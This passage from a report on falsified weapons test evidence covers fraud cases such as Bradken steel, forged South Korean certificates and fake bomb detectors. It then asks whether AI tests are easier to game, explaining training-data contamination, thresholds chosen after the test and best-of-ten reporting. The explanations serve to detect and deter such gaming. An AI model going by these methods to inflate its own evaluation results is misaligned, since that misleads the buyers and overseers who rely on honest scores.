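The act also raises the chance of detection by rewarding insiders. A private person can sue on the government's behalf in a *qui tam* action. The suit stays secret for at least 60 days while officials investigate and decide whether to take it over. If they decline, the whistleblower can continue alone. A successful whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. In the invented case that would be $135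 million to $270 million, which might persuade an engineer with a copy of the original log to come forward.

Companies that confess or cooperate can get a reduced penalty. If the supplier paid double the loss instead of triple, *S* would fall to $600 million and the threshold would rise to 33 per cent. The reduction makes sense only if it brings in enough confessions to make up for the lighter penalty.

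In fiscal 2025 the government recovered $633.9 million in cases where the Pentagon was the main victim, compared with $98.3 million in 2024 and $556.9 million in 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*. These figures count settlements and judgments, some of which may not have been collected. Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes that more than $2.8 billion of the year's $6.8 billion across all fields was still under appeal. Defence recoveries since October 1986 total $7.7 billion, or just under $200 million a year from all the country's defence suppliers combined, which is about the same as the hypothetical gain from a single false test.

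Nobody can calculate *p* from these figures without knowing how many false results have gone undetected. The statistics also combine false test reports with overcharging and every other kind of fraud. Mendoza, in *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, calculates that recoveries from whistleblower suits equalled about 0.076 per cent of federal spending, and argues that billions of dollars of fraud remain undetected. Mendoza was writing for a group that supports whistleblowers, and most federal spending is presumably honest, so the percentage is weak evidence of the chance of catching a particular cheat.

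The fall in new defence cases opened by the government is worrying. In fiscal 1987 the government opened 236 on its own initiative, and whistleblowers filed 21 defence suits. In 2025 the government opened 25. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits that year, 41 of them about defence. Suppliers may have become more honest, or investigators may be looking less. The Pentagon test office, which now has fewer staff, may also be catching fewer problems.

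### The challenge to whistleblower suits

Whistleblower suits produced 84 per cent of the defence recoveries in fiscal 2025, so a constitutional challenge to them that arose in a medical case matters for defence too. In *Zafirov*, an employee accused a health-care company of defrauding Medicare, the public health insurance programme. A district court ruled that the employee was exercising a power that the Constitution reserves for properly appointed officers.

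On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling. It held that whistleblowers are not officers, because their role ends with the case. It sent two other arguments, both about the President's control of executive power, back to the lower court. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), every appeals court to consider such challenges has rejected them, but three Supreme Court justices have signalled interest in the question. The challenges are likely to continue, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Ruling Won't Prevent Qui Tam Constitutional Tests*.

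For now the suits remain lawful. If the Supreme Court struck them down, the government could still sue suppliers itself, but it would lose the people who usually bring it the evidence. A narrower ruling, against only the suits that whistleblowers pursue without the government, would reduce recoveries much less, because those suits brought in $8 million of the 2025 defence total.

The government can also end a whistleblower's suit over the whistleblower's objections. In November 2026 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, upheld the government's decision to do this in a suit about Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government had argued that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would be very burdensome to litigate. Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, wrote that the claims "remain the Government's to control". By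 the same reasoning, the government could seek to end a suit about a weapon it urgently needs, although the whistleblower would be entitled to a hearing.

### A job for the buyer

Darleen Druyun, the Air Force's top career procurement official, oversaw dozens of Boeing contracts. In 2000 Boeing hired her daughter and future son-in-law at her request. In October 2002, while she was responsible for a plan to lease tanker aircraft from Boeing, she secretly met its finance chief, Michael Sears, at Orlando airport to discuss working there herself, according to Government Executive's *Former Air Force acquisition official released from jail* (2005). JURIST's *Former Boeing CFO sentenced* (2005) reports that the job was worth $250,000. She started in January 2003, and Boeing dismissed her that November.

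Druyun pleaded guilty to a conflict-of-interest conspiracy in April 2004 but insisted that her offence was technical and that she had protected the government's interests. After the plea, according to HeraldNet's *Tanker figure sentenced*, she failed a lie-detector test and admitted altering her journals to support her story. Jablonski's *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison* reports that she also admitted accepting a higher price for the tankers than she thought appropriate, partly as a "parting gift to Boeing".

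Druyun received nine months in prison and a $5,000 fine, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Former US Air Force Official Sentenced After Pleading Guilty* (2004). Sears received four months and a $250,000 fine, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia (2005) announced. But Boeing avoided criminal charges and paid $615 million to settle both the Druyun affair and the dispute over Lockheed's documents.

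The case proves that a supplier's favours influenced an official's decisions on a deal worth more than $20 billion, which the government later cancelled. The corruption concerned price and contract terms. The case does not show that anyone forged a test result or that the tanker performed worse than Boeing claimed. It matters for testing because officials with similar power can also decide how much evidence to demand from a supplier, and some of them hope to work in the industry later.

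### A squadron that protected its aircraft

The Marines who falsified the V-22's maintenance records were not paid to do so. The Pentagon had planned to decide on full-rate production in December 2000, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Aircraft* (2000). In November the Pentagon test office reported that the aircraft needed too much maintenance and was not available often enough. Another crash killed four Marines in December, and by 15 December the defence secretary had postponed the decision.

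Five days later, the Marines' only V-22 squadron began to falsify its records. In a secret recording, its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Odin Leberman, told the squadron it needed to lie or manipulate the data because "this program is in jeopardy". The falsification ended on 11 January 2001, according to CBS News' *More Bad News For The Osprey* (2001). The next day, the Navy secretary's office received the tape and an anonymous letter, a general said in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2001).

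The writer, who claimed to be an Osprey mechanic, alleged more than two years of deception. News On 6's *INVESTIGATION finds Osprey commander falsified aircraft records* (2001) reports that the Marine Corps handed the inquiry to the Pentagon's inspector general to avoid any appearance of bias. After 700 interviews and a search of more than 219,000 emails, the investigators confirmed about three weeks of falsification. They concluded that Leberman had felt pressure from superiors but found no evidence that any of them had ordered or suggested the lies. The head of Marine aviation had earlier denied that commanders were under pressure to show better readiness, the share of aircraft fit for duty.

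The investigation proved that officers will falsify performance data to protect a programme, without a bribe or help from the supplier. The False Claims Act would be a poor deterrent in such a case, because the officers were not claiming money. But the falsified data were a squadron's maintenance and readiness records, not the results of the operational test, which had already produced an unfavourable report. The false records did not win approval for production either. That decision was already on hold, and Time reported that the exposure of the records helped to keep it there. The inspector general also found that the false records had played no part in the crashes.

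The Marines could also make readiness look better without entering false data. According to Cole, one general reported that 73 per cent of the aircraft were ready, while a more detailed method gave 47 per cent. Choosing the method that gives the higher figure is gaming if the aim is to mislead, but the choice alone doesn't prove that aim.

AIN's *Officers found liable in Marine Osprey inquiry* reports that three of the eight Marines charged over the false records were found liable at administrative hearings. Leberman and a more senior colonel received letters of reprimand, and a captain received no punishment. Navy auditors also found that 9 of 15 Marine aviation squadrons had overstated their readiness, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* for mid-2001. The Inspector General's *MV-22 Squadrons Could Improve Reporting of Mission Capability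 Rates and Readiness* (2013) found that five of six V-22 squadrons had calculated their rates from faulty inventory reports and work orders. Its published summary attributes those rates to errors and does not allege fraud.

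## How have defence test results been falsified?

The Osprey squadron falsified maintenance records, but people in other programmes have corrupted the test evidence itself. They have invented results, prepared a special specimen for the testers, and sold bomb detectors that could not detect anything. Who could have noticed depended largely on where in the process the evidence was corrupted.

### Results that nobody obtained

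Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, casts steel for the hulls of US Navy submarines. The Navy sets minimum levels of strength and toughness so that the steel will not fail in a collision or in certain "wartime scenarios" (KNKX, 2022). From 1985 to 2017, the foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, changed failing laboratory results to passing ones.

Thomas falsified test results for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of the castings the foundry made for the Navy, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The castings went into 30 submarines. Over 32 years, this averaged seven or eight productions a year, few enough for one person to falsify alone.

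In May 2017 a laboratory employee found altered test cards and other discrepancies in the records. Court filings contain no evidence that Bradken's managers knew before then. The company told the Navy about the discrepancies but then made misleading statements suggesting that fraud was not the cause. Bradken later admitted that these statements had hindered the Navy's investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020).

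Thomas pleaded guilty to major fraud and in February 2022 received 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine. The judge called it "a crime of pride and ego". Prosecutors also charged Bradken but agreed to dismiss the charge after three years if the company kept to certain terms, including new laboratory controls and a trade magazine article about its failures. Bradken paid $10.9 million to settle the civil claims, less than the Navy had spent on assessing the steel and the risk to the submarines. By the time Thomas was sentenced, that assessment had cost nearly $14 million, including 50,000 hours of engineering work.

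A supplier can also forge a certificate without doing a test. In November 2013 South Korea's Defense Agency for Technology and Quality, which checks military supplies, accused 34 contractors of fabricating test results for parts and materials, according to UPI's *South Korea accuses contractors of falsifying test results* (2013). By March 2014 the Korean press was putting the number of forged test reports at 2,749. South Korea's nuclear industry also had a forged-certificate scandal in the same period.

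The agency maintained that the forgeries had not seriously affected any equipment, though it planned to recall every item and make the contractors pay for replacements. Its claim is hard to assess without testing the parts. A part with a forged certificate may be sound, since a supplier might forge one just to save the laboratory's fee, but nobody can know until it is tested. The agency was also judging the damage from forgeries that the state's checks had already failed to catch.

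Some buyers make forgery easier by accepting equipment before checking its test certificates. In 2010 South Korea began a 489.2 billion won ($436 million) project to buy three minehunting ships. The Korea Herald (2015) reported that the country's procurement agency accepted two types of underwater search equipment without checking the test certificates. Officials received the certificates later and found they were forged, so the agency could not check whether the equipment was fit for the ships.

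A four-week inspection of the project also found that the ships' main sonar fell short of the military's requirements. The agency expected the faulty parts to delay the ships by at least a year. The same sonar had already held up delivery of a salvage ship, the *Tongyeong*. Prosecutors sought to arrest a former Navy chief, Hwang Ki-chul, over the salvage ship, but the courts later acquitted him.

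South Korean officials have supplied a missing test result themselves. In December 2021 the military bought helmets for 4.3 billion won ($3.3 million) on the understanding that it would inspect them after delivery. It said the purchase was urgent because peacekeepers abroad needed helmets. Lee's *BAI castigates military for purchase of defective helmets* (2023) reports that state auditors found only 7 per cent of the helmets were for peacekeepers and that the real aim was to avoid losing the budget.

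A US laboratory then declined to test how well the helmets absorbed impact because Velcro on the outside made the measurement impossible. The army's logistics command had advised the staff in charge to remove the Velcro, but they had left it on. The staff still reported that the helmets met all the requirements for impact absorption. Troops received the helmets in October 2022. The following August, the auditors exposed the false report and recommended at least suspending the people responsible.

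Shin reported in September 2015 that, in a much larger purchase worth 589 billion won, prosecutors had indicted at least seven navy figures for forging test certificates so that the Wildcat helicopter would qualify. They also accused a former minister of taking about 1.4 billion won in bribes from the manufacturer. An indictment is only an accusation, but in this case the suspected forgers were the customer's own officers.

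South Korea's procurement agency has since announced several reforms. *DAPA Fails to End Corruption... Every Measure Falls Short* (Yang, 2026) reports that, after a new bribery case in 2026, the agency decided to pick the committees that evaluate bids at random and to discard each bid's highest and lowest scores. Those changes make it harder to win a contract by bribing one evaluator, but they would not stop a supplier from forging a certificate.

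### A vest made for the test

South Korea tests body armour by firing six shots at a vest: one just below the neck, three in the centre and one on each side. The vest fails if a bullet penetrates it or leaves a dent at least 44 millimetres deep. A manufacturer that knows where the shots will land can strengthen those places and save money on the rest.

In December 2021 the procurement agency ordered 56,280 bulletproof vests for 10.8 billion won, about $8 million. The manufacturer added layers to the areas the testers would shoot at, and the vest passed. *Army's bulletproof vests not so bulletproof, audit reveals* (Lee, 2023) reports that a state research institute had received the designs of these extra layers before the test. According to the auditors, the institute did not give the designs to the agency that ran the test, and it vouched for the vests although it knew their flaws.

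Deliveries began in April 2022, and 49,622 vests had reached the military by the time the auditors published their findings in May 2023. In the auditors' own tests, shots outside the reinforced areas left dents 44 millimetres deep. According to Lee's later article, the vests that soldiers received lacked the extra layers that the test samples had.

The auditors recommended that the agency replace the substandard vests and limit the company's future bids, and they proposed penalties for two people at the institute. These are an audit board's findings, not convictions, and Lee mentions no bribe. The bullets and the dents in the first test were real, so the manufacturer gamed the test rather than inventing a result. The institute's silence is more troubling, because its staff had the one document that would have shown the testers they should aim elsewhere.

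Random aim would probably have exposed the trick. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra layers covered 30 per cent of the vest and that a shot anywhere else would leave too deep a dent. The chance that six random shots would all hit the strengthened part is 0.3 to the sixth power, or about 0.07 per cent. Fixed aim points let laboratories compare one vest with another, so testers could keep them and add a few random shots, which would serve the same purpose as held-out test data for software.

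### Conditions that the weapon could pass

Disputes over whether test conditions were too easy are harder to settle, because testers can usually give a reason for each condition they chose. The US Army was involved in two such disputes in the 1980s.

The Bradley is an armoured vehicle that carries infantry along with fuel, shells and anti-tank missiles. James Burton, an Air Force colonel in the defence secretary's office, wanted the Army to fire Soviet-type weapons at fully loaded Bradleys. He accused the Army of filling fuel tanks with water, keeping live ammunition out of the vehicle and choosing weak warheads. Each would make a fire or explosion less likely.

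The Army replied that it was testing in stages. Its engineers already knew that a hit on stored ammunition could destroy the vehicle, and an explosion would also destroy the instruments. By firing at an unloaded Bradley, they could measure the spray of fragments, repair the damage and fire again. The Army also pointed out that the Bradley was not designed to withstand heavy anti-tank weapons.

The Army's plan to fire at Bradleys with water in their fuel tanks made sense as engineering. But such a test supports only claims about fragments, and a report would mislead if it used the results to show how soldiers would fare in a loaded Bradley. In 1986 Congress passed a law requiring realistic live-fire tests of major vehicles "configured for combat", meaning with their normal fuel and explosives on board. The Army later fired at loaded Bradleys and improved the vehicle's protection, and no court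 found that anyone had falsified a result.

The Sergeant York was a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. Critics complained that the Army had fitted radar reflectors to its target drones, which made them easier to find, and that range staff had blown up drones by remote control, which could make a miss look like a kill. The Army replied that a small drone needs reflectors to look like a full-sized aircraft on radar, and that safety officers destroy damaged drones before they can stray off the range.

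Both explanations are plausible. An outsider could check the second if a log recorded the gunfire's effect separately from the safety officer's command. In August 1985 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the gun after the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion on it. Further trials that year had shown too little improvement over existing weapons to justify the cost. The gun's defenders could fairly add that the threat had changed, since newer Soviet helicopters could attack from beyond its range.

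### A supplier's score for itself

In self-attestation, the buyer accepts a supplier's own statement without an outside check. MORSECORP, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had contracts with the US Army and Air Force that required a set of computer-security controls. In January 2021 it reported to the Pentagon a score of 104 for its own controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the score was actually −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

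MORSECORP did not correct its entry in the Pentagon's system until June 2023, 11 months after the consultant's warning and three months after the government subpoenaed it. By then its head of security, Kevin Berich, had filed a whistleblower suit, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) notes. The company admitted the facts and agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which Berich was to receive $851,000.

The settlement does not explain the first score. Somebody who misunderstood the controls might have reported 104 in good faith. But good faith is a much weaker explanation for why the company left that score in place for 11 months after the consultant's warning, when it knew of the lower one.

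The Pentagon had the wrong score for nearly two and a half years. The score measured how well the company protected military data, so the case proves nothing about the quality of its software. But it shows how far a supplier's assessment of itself can differ from an outsider's, even on a fixed list of controls.

### Detectors with nothing inside

In the 2000s several British sellers offered armies and police forces a hand-held "detector" for explosives and drugs. It had a plastic grip, no battery, and an antenna that swung when the operator's wrist moved slightly. An operator who knows where a bomb is can tilt the grip without noticing, so the device seems to work in an open demonstration, and the operator may sincerely believe that it does.

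James McCormick sold one version of the fake bomb detector, the ADE 651, which he had modelled on a novelty golf-ball finder. He is thought to have made £50 million from more than 7,000 devices, according to the BBC's *Fake bomb detector seller James McCormick jailed*. Iraq was the main customer, and its police often used the device at checkpoints instead of searching vehicles by hand.

The inspector-general of Iraq's interior ministry investigated the ADE 651 in 2008, found that it did not work and advised against buying it. The ministry bought it anyway. The general who ran its counter-explosives unit told the BBC that his staff had successfully tested the device several times. An Iraqi court later convicted him of taking bribes from McCormick, but the conviction did not cover his false claim about testing.

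Britain banned exports of such devices to Iraq and Afghanistan in January 2010, after a BBC investigation. In 2013 a London court sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison for fraud, and the judge said the false sense of security had contributed to death and injury. Some Iraqi checkpoints kept using fake detectors until at least July 2016, when the prime minister ordered the police to stop.

Other sellers were convicted after McCormick. Gary Bolton, whose company made the similar GT200, was sentenced to seven years in prison in 2013. Samuel Tree, who assembled a third version of the device in a garden shed, received three and a half years in 2014, and his wife Joan received 300 hours of community work, according to the BBC's *Fake bomb detector husband jailed for three years*. She also received a suspended prison sentence, according to the BBC's *The story of the fake bomb detectors*.

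Thai authorities bought 1,354 GT200 detectors between 2005 and 2010 for more than 1.13 billion baht, according to Thai PBS World's *GT200*. Sellers had rigged demonstrations and told users that opening the device could damage its technology. Doubts spread in late 2009, when a GT200 failed to detect a car bomb that killed one person and injured dozens, and another bomb exploded two weeks later despite the use of the device.

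In February 2010 Thailand's science ministry arranged a blind test, in which the operators did not know where the explosives were. In each of 20 trials, staff hid explosives in one of four boxes. The operators chose the right box 4 times, the prime minister announced, as Reuters' *THAILAND* (2010) reports. Somebody guessing would be right in a quarter of the trials, or 5 times out of 20 on average. The chance that a guesser gets exactly *k* right is

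C(20, *k*) × (¼)ᵏ × (¾)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of 20. This gives 0.3 per cent for no correct guesses, 2.1 per cent for one, 6.7 per cent for two and 13.4 per cent for three. Those chances add up to about 22.5 per cent, so a guesser would do as well as the GT200, or better, about 77 per cent of the time. A detector that worked in 80 per cent of trials would score 4 or fewer about once in 70 million such tests.

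Twenty trials are too few to rule out a very slight ability to detect bombs. A device that was right 30 per cent of the time would score 4 or fewer in about a quarter of 20-trial tests. But a detector that weak would be almost as dangerous as a useless one, because soldiers would still walk past most of the bombs.

Physicists in Mexico, where the armed forces had bought more than 800 GT200s, tested the device both openly and blind. The Mexican army had earlier refused an offer of a scientific test, citing the terms of its purchase contract. It took part in October 2011 only because a judge ordered it to, in a criminal trial where a GT200 reading was part of the evidence. *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, 2013) reports that before the test, two soldiers certified to operate the device signed a statement that the room, the boxes and the sample suited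 it, which made it harder to blame the conditions afterwards.

In the open stage, one soldier hid more than 1,600 stimulant pills and four bullets in one of eight boxes while the operator watched. The operator found them in all four attempts. In the blind stage, a physicist chose each box with three coin tosses while the soldier who would search for the sample waited in another room. The searches found it only 3 times out of 20. Guessing would find it 2.5 times on average, and at least 3 times in about 46 per cent of such tests. The room and the sample were the same in both stages, but the searcher knew where the sample was only in the open stage, which is the most likely reason for the perfect score.

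The Thai prime minister stopped further purchases after the blind test, but the army chief would not order soldiers to stop using the devices. The Thai courts had to decide who had known that the device was useless. They convicted the head of the main distributor, Avia Satcom, three times, with sentences totalling 27 years in prison, according to Thai PBS World. In the third case the court acquitted two of the company's employees because they were only employees.

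Another court acquitted Jackson Electronics, which had supplied eight detectors to a Thai military agency. The company had demonstrated the devices and handed out a catalogue containing false claims, but the court found no evidence that it had helped prepare the catalogue, according to the Bangkok Post's *Importer of bogus bomb detectors acquitted of fraud*. The prosecution also failed to prove that the company's executive knew the claims were false, according to The Nation Thailand's *Court dismisses fraud case over bogus GT200 bomb detectors*. Proof that a product does not work is not enough to convict its seller, because the seller, like the customer, may have believed in it.

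A Thai court also sentenced a former governor of Yala province to eight years in prison for malfeasance over two contracts to buy the GT200, and sentenced 11 other officials, Thai PBS World reported. The defendants could appeal. Thai PBS World also reported that the army had bought 757 of the devices, more than any other agency, but that prosecutors had not indicted any top military officer over the purchases.

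The army won 683 million baht in compensation from the distributor, in a ruling that became final in March 2022. That same month, 12 years after the blind test had settled whether the devices worked, the army awarded a 7.5 million baht contract to examine all 757 of them as evidence for the lawsuit, according to *'No need' to assess dud bomb detectors* (Laohong, 2022).

### Who found out, and how

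| Case | What was wrong with the evidence | Who exposed it | Time before exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradken steel | The laboratory's director changed failing results to passes | A laboratory employee | 32 years | Director jailed for 30 months; company paid $10.9 million |
| 34 South Korean contractors | Suppliers fabricated test results | The state's quality agency | Unknown | Agency planned recalls; contractors faced possible bans |
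| South Korean minehunters | Somebody forged certificates, and the buyer accepted the equipment before checking them | The procurement agency, after delivery | Less than five years from the start of the project | Faulty parts delayed the ships by at least a year |
| South Korean helmets | Staff reported a pass without a valid impact test | State auditors | About a year and a half | Auditors recommended suspensions |
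| South Korean vests | The manufacturer strengthened the places where test shots land | State auditors | About a year from first delivery | Auditors proposed penalties for two people and limits on the company's bids |
| MORSECORP | The company reported 104 for itself; a consultant found −142 | An outside consultant, then an insider's lawsuit | 18 months until the consultant's warning | $4.6 million settlement |
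| ADE 651 in Iraq | The device had no working principle | An Iraqi inspector-general, whose advice the ministry ignored, then journalists | About two years from Iraq's large orders to the export ban | Seller jailed for ten years; Iraqi officials jailed for bribery |
| GT200 in Thailand | The device had no working principle | Failures in use raised doubts, and a blind test confirmed them | About five years | Convictions of a distributor and officials; acquittals of an importer and two employees |
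| GT200 in Mexico | The device had no working principle | Physicists, in a blind test that a judge ordered | At least three years | Maker jailed for seven years in Britain |

The table leaves out the Bradley and the Sergeant York, where nobody proved fraud, and the Wildcat indictments. In every case it includes, the false evidence had passed the buyer's ordinary checks. Those checks may still work well, because forgeries they catch early seldom become scandals.

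The people who exposed these cases needed very different kinds of access. Thomas's colleague had to see the original test cards, while the auditors needed only some vests and someone to run a firing test, and the Thai scientists needed only four boxes and some explosives. When the only proof is in a supplier's records, outsiders may never see it, and an insider's allegation can remain in dispute for years, as one about missile-defence software did.

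Nobody can calculate a rate of falsification from these cases because the number of undetected cases is unknown. The nine in the table could be most of the total or a small fraction of it. Even a thorough count of known cases can miss fraud that has gone on for decades. A count made in 2016 would have missed Bradken, where Thomas had already been falsifying results for 31 years.

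## Is an AI test easier to falsify than other weapons tests?

An AI supplier can often produce a misleading result without falsifying any records, whereas Elaine Thomas had to alter a record each time a Bradken casting failed. The supplier can rerun software in minutes at almost no cost, and it usually chooses the training data, the runs to report and the version to deliver. A misleading score can also arise by accident, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether it was deliberate.

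### Answers the software has already seen

An image-recognition system that was trained on the pictures in its own test can pass from memory, a problem AI engineers call contamination. Suppose a system finds 80 per cent of vehicles in new pictures but has memorised half of the test pictures from its training data. It would score about 90 per cent, because it would find every vehicle in the memorised half and 80 per cent of those in the other half.

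Contamination often happens without any intent to cheat, because language models learn from vast amounts of internet text, including published tests and their answers. For *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam looked for signs of this in SWE-bench, a popular test in which a model repairs faults in real open-source programs. They gave models only the written description of a fault and asked which file contained it. Models named the right file up to 76 per cent of the time for programs in the benchmark, but at most 53 per cent for programs outside it. The gap suggests memorisation, though the outside programs may also have been harder.

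In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a widely used version of SWE-bench. It had found that every leading model it checked, including its own, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions.

Military test pictures are usually secret, so a model is less likely to pick them up from the internet, but the supplier may have collected the pictures itself. If an engineer divides a drone video at random between training and testing, nearly identical frames will accidentally end up in both sets. An engineer who trains on the test pictures on purpose is gaming the test, and a supplier that knowingly certifies those pictures as unseen is making a false statement, which may be fraud. The score would be the same in all three cases, so an investigator would need the training data, and perhaps the engineers' messages, to tell them apart.

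### A threshold chosen afterwards

A recogniser typically scores each object by how much it resembles an armoured vehicle and marks those above a threshold. Suppose a trial includes 100 armoured vehicles and 200 lorries. At a low threshold, the recogniser marks 95 of the vehicles but also 40 of the lorries. At a high threshold, it marks only 2 of the lorries but also only 70 of the vehicles. A supplier could truthfully report that it finds "up to 95 per cent" of vehicles and wrongly marks "as few as 1 per cent" of lorries, although no single threshold achieves both.

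Engineers have to try several thresholds to find a good one. But if they choose the one that does best on the test pictures, part of the score is luck and will disappear in the field. An engineer may not realise this, but a supplier that does and still presents the score as a fair prediction is gaming the test. If the contract fixed the threshold in advance and the supplier hides the result at that threshold, it has falsified the report.

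Schools in the United States have had this problem with scanners from Evolv Technologies, which use AI to look for weapons on people walking through. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of making false claims about how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. According to the agency's complaint, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that was used to stab a student in October 2022. After the school changed the sensitivity setting, the false alarm rate reached 50 per cent.

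Evolv settled without admitting the allegations or paying a fine. The settlement barred it from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. The company stressed that the case was about its past marketing, not whether its system worked.

The public report on an outside test of the scanner also left out the worst result. The BBC reported in 2022 that testers at an American centre for security at sports events had found that the scanner missed large knives in 42 per cent of 24 walk-throughs. The centre's public report gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. Evolv argued that publishing such details would help attackers. That is a reasonable concern, but a military supplier could use the same argument to keep almost any failure secret.

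### The best of ten attempts

Suppose a contract requires the recogniser to succeed in at least 45 of 50 cases, and its true success rate is 80 per cent. On average it will succeed in 40. The chance that it passes a single honest test is

Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 45 to 50

which comes to about 4.8 per cent. If the supplier runs the test ten times and reports only the best score, the chance of a pass is

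1 − (1 − 0.048)¹⁰

or about 39 per cent. After 15 attempts, a pass is more likely than not. The reported run is genuine and its log is accurate, but the buyer has learned almost nothing about whether the recogniser meets the requirement.

The trick would fail if the buyer saw all ten runs. Together they would contain about 400 successes in 500 cases, and a system that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has less than a one in 100 million chance of reaching 450.

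The calculation assumes that each attempt uses 50 fresh cases. Repeating the same 50 helps the supplier less, because the software tends to fail the same hard cases each time. Software that always gives the same answer to the same picture would get the same score on all ten attempts. To get a different score, the supplier would have to change something between attempts, such as the threshold or the training, which engineers do routinely.

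Commercial AI developers have used a version of this method on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to compare their answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, reported that some developers could test many versions privately and withhold the scores they disliked. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models. With 27 independent attempts, the hypothetical recogniser would have about a 74 per cent chance of passing. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta. The website's operators disputed some of the findings and said that any developer could test models before release.

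Nine failed runs don't prove wrongdoing, because developers improve software by testing it repeatedly. If the contract lets the supplier choose which run counts, reporting the best one is gaming. A supplier that hides the other nine by telling the buyer there was only one run has falsified the result. The explanation may also be innocent, for example if an engineer believes that a fault, since repaired, spoiled the earlier runs.

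A missile maker would find this much harder, because the buyer knows about each of its few test flights.

### Another version, or easier conditions

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Chatbot Arena ranking for one of the models. The ranking belonged to an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The version that the public could download later ranked 32nd. Meta disclosed the experimental version in its announcement, but a reader who saw only the ranking would have formed the wrong impression.

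A military buyer can receive a version of an AI system that was never tested, even if the supplier doesn't intend to mislead. The supplier may retrain the recogniser after the trial to fix a fault, and the new version may be better in most conditions but worse in snow. Kapusta and colleagues note that an AI system can also change after deployment if it keeps learning, and call for periodic re-testing and careful control of versions. If a supplier knowingly delivers an untested version under the tested version's certificate, the certificate is false.

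The Pentagon's rules for buying software give programme offices little help in managing AI models. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced an imaginary AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning documents required by the Pentagon's software pathway. They found weak or missing directions on how to trace a model's versions, when to retrain it and what to do if its performance drifts. Supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps, but local offices had to work out for themselves how to apply it. The study assessed what the documents require, so it cannot show how well real programmes cope.

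An average score can hide how easy the test conditions were. If 950 of 1,000 test pictures show desert and 50 show snow, a recogniser that succeeds in every desert picture and fails in every snowy one still scores 95 per cent. The mix may reflect only which pictures were available, and Kapusta and colleagues point out that testers may need more data than they can feasibly collect. But a supplier that leaves out snowy pictures because it knows the recogniser fails on them is gaming the test, much like the manufacturer that strengthened its vests where the shots would land.

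### The missile-defence test of June 1997

The closest military precedent involved software far simpler than a modern AI model. In the 1990s the Pentagon was developing a "kill vehicle", the part of a missile-defence interceptor that collides with an enemy warhead in space. The vehicle needed software to distinguish the warhead from any decoys released alongside it. The defence company TRW wrote this software for a design by Rockwell, whose part in the project Boeing later took over.

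TRW hired the engineer Nira Schwartz in September 1995. The following February she told the company that a planned addition to the software could not pick out the features that distinguished one object from another, and demanded that TRW inform Rockwell and the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March 1996, and in April she sued under the False Claims Act. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *military contractor faked tests millions wasted*, she alleged that TRW had certified a success rate above 95 per cent in picking out warheads when the true rate was between 5 and 15 per cent.

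TRW removed the addition that October, saying it needed more computing power than the vehicle had. Schwartz later extended the suit to cover TRW's basic software and a flight test in June 1997, more than a year after she had left. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) is the fullest public account of that test.

A rocket carried Boeing's infrared sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and several decoys, without trying to hit anything. TRW then ran its software on the ground. The software compared each object's signal with reference data, which were predictions of how each type of object should look, and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. Officials had decided just before the flight to assess the software this way. The processing tools were not ready, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand.

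The sensor did not cool properly, its power supply created noise, and its false alarms exceeded Boeing's own limit by more than 200 to 1. Boeing had known about some of these problems and had waived most of its requirements before the test. In August 1997 the two companies reported that the test was a "success" and that the software had picked out the warhead. They described several of the faults in their longer report, but in its summary they called the sensor's performance "excellent".

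In April 1998, after questions from officials and investigators, the companies stated in writing that the software's success was based on about one-third of the signals collected. They had left out most of the signals from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating. TRW explained that the interruptions would have made the software lose track of the objects and start again.

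The companies had also left out some signals from the last seconds, for disputed reasons. Schwartz alleged that they did so because the software had begun to choose a decoy. Outside scientists who reviewed the test for the programme office reported that TRW had stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that the cut came several seconds earlier. Boeing said the signals blurred as the sensor flew past, but GAO could not confirm that the companies had used all the unblurred signals.

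The April report restored a few of those seconds. With them included, the software ranked one decoy higher but still ranked the mock warhead first. GAO could not determine what the software would have chosen if the rest had been included. TRW said it had also run a larger set of signals shortly before the longer August report and got the same result, but GAO found no such analysis in that report.

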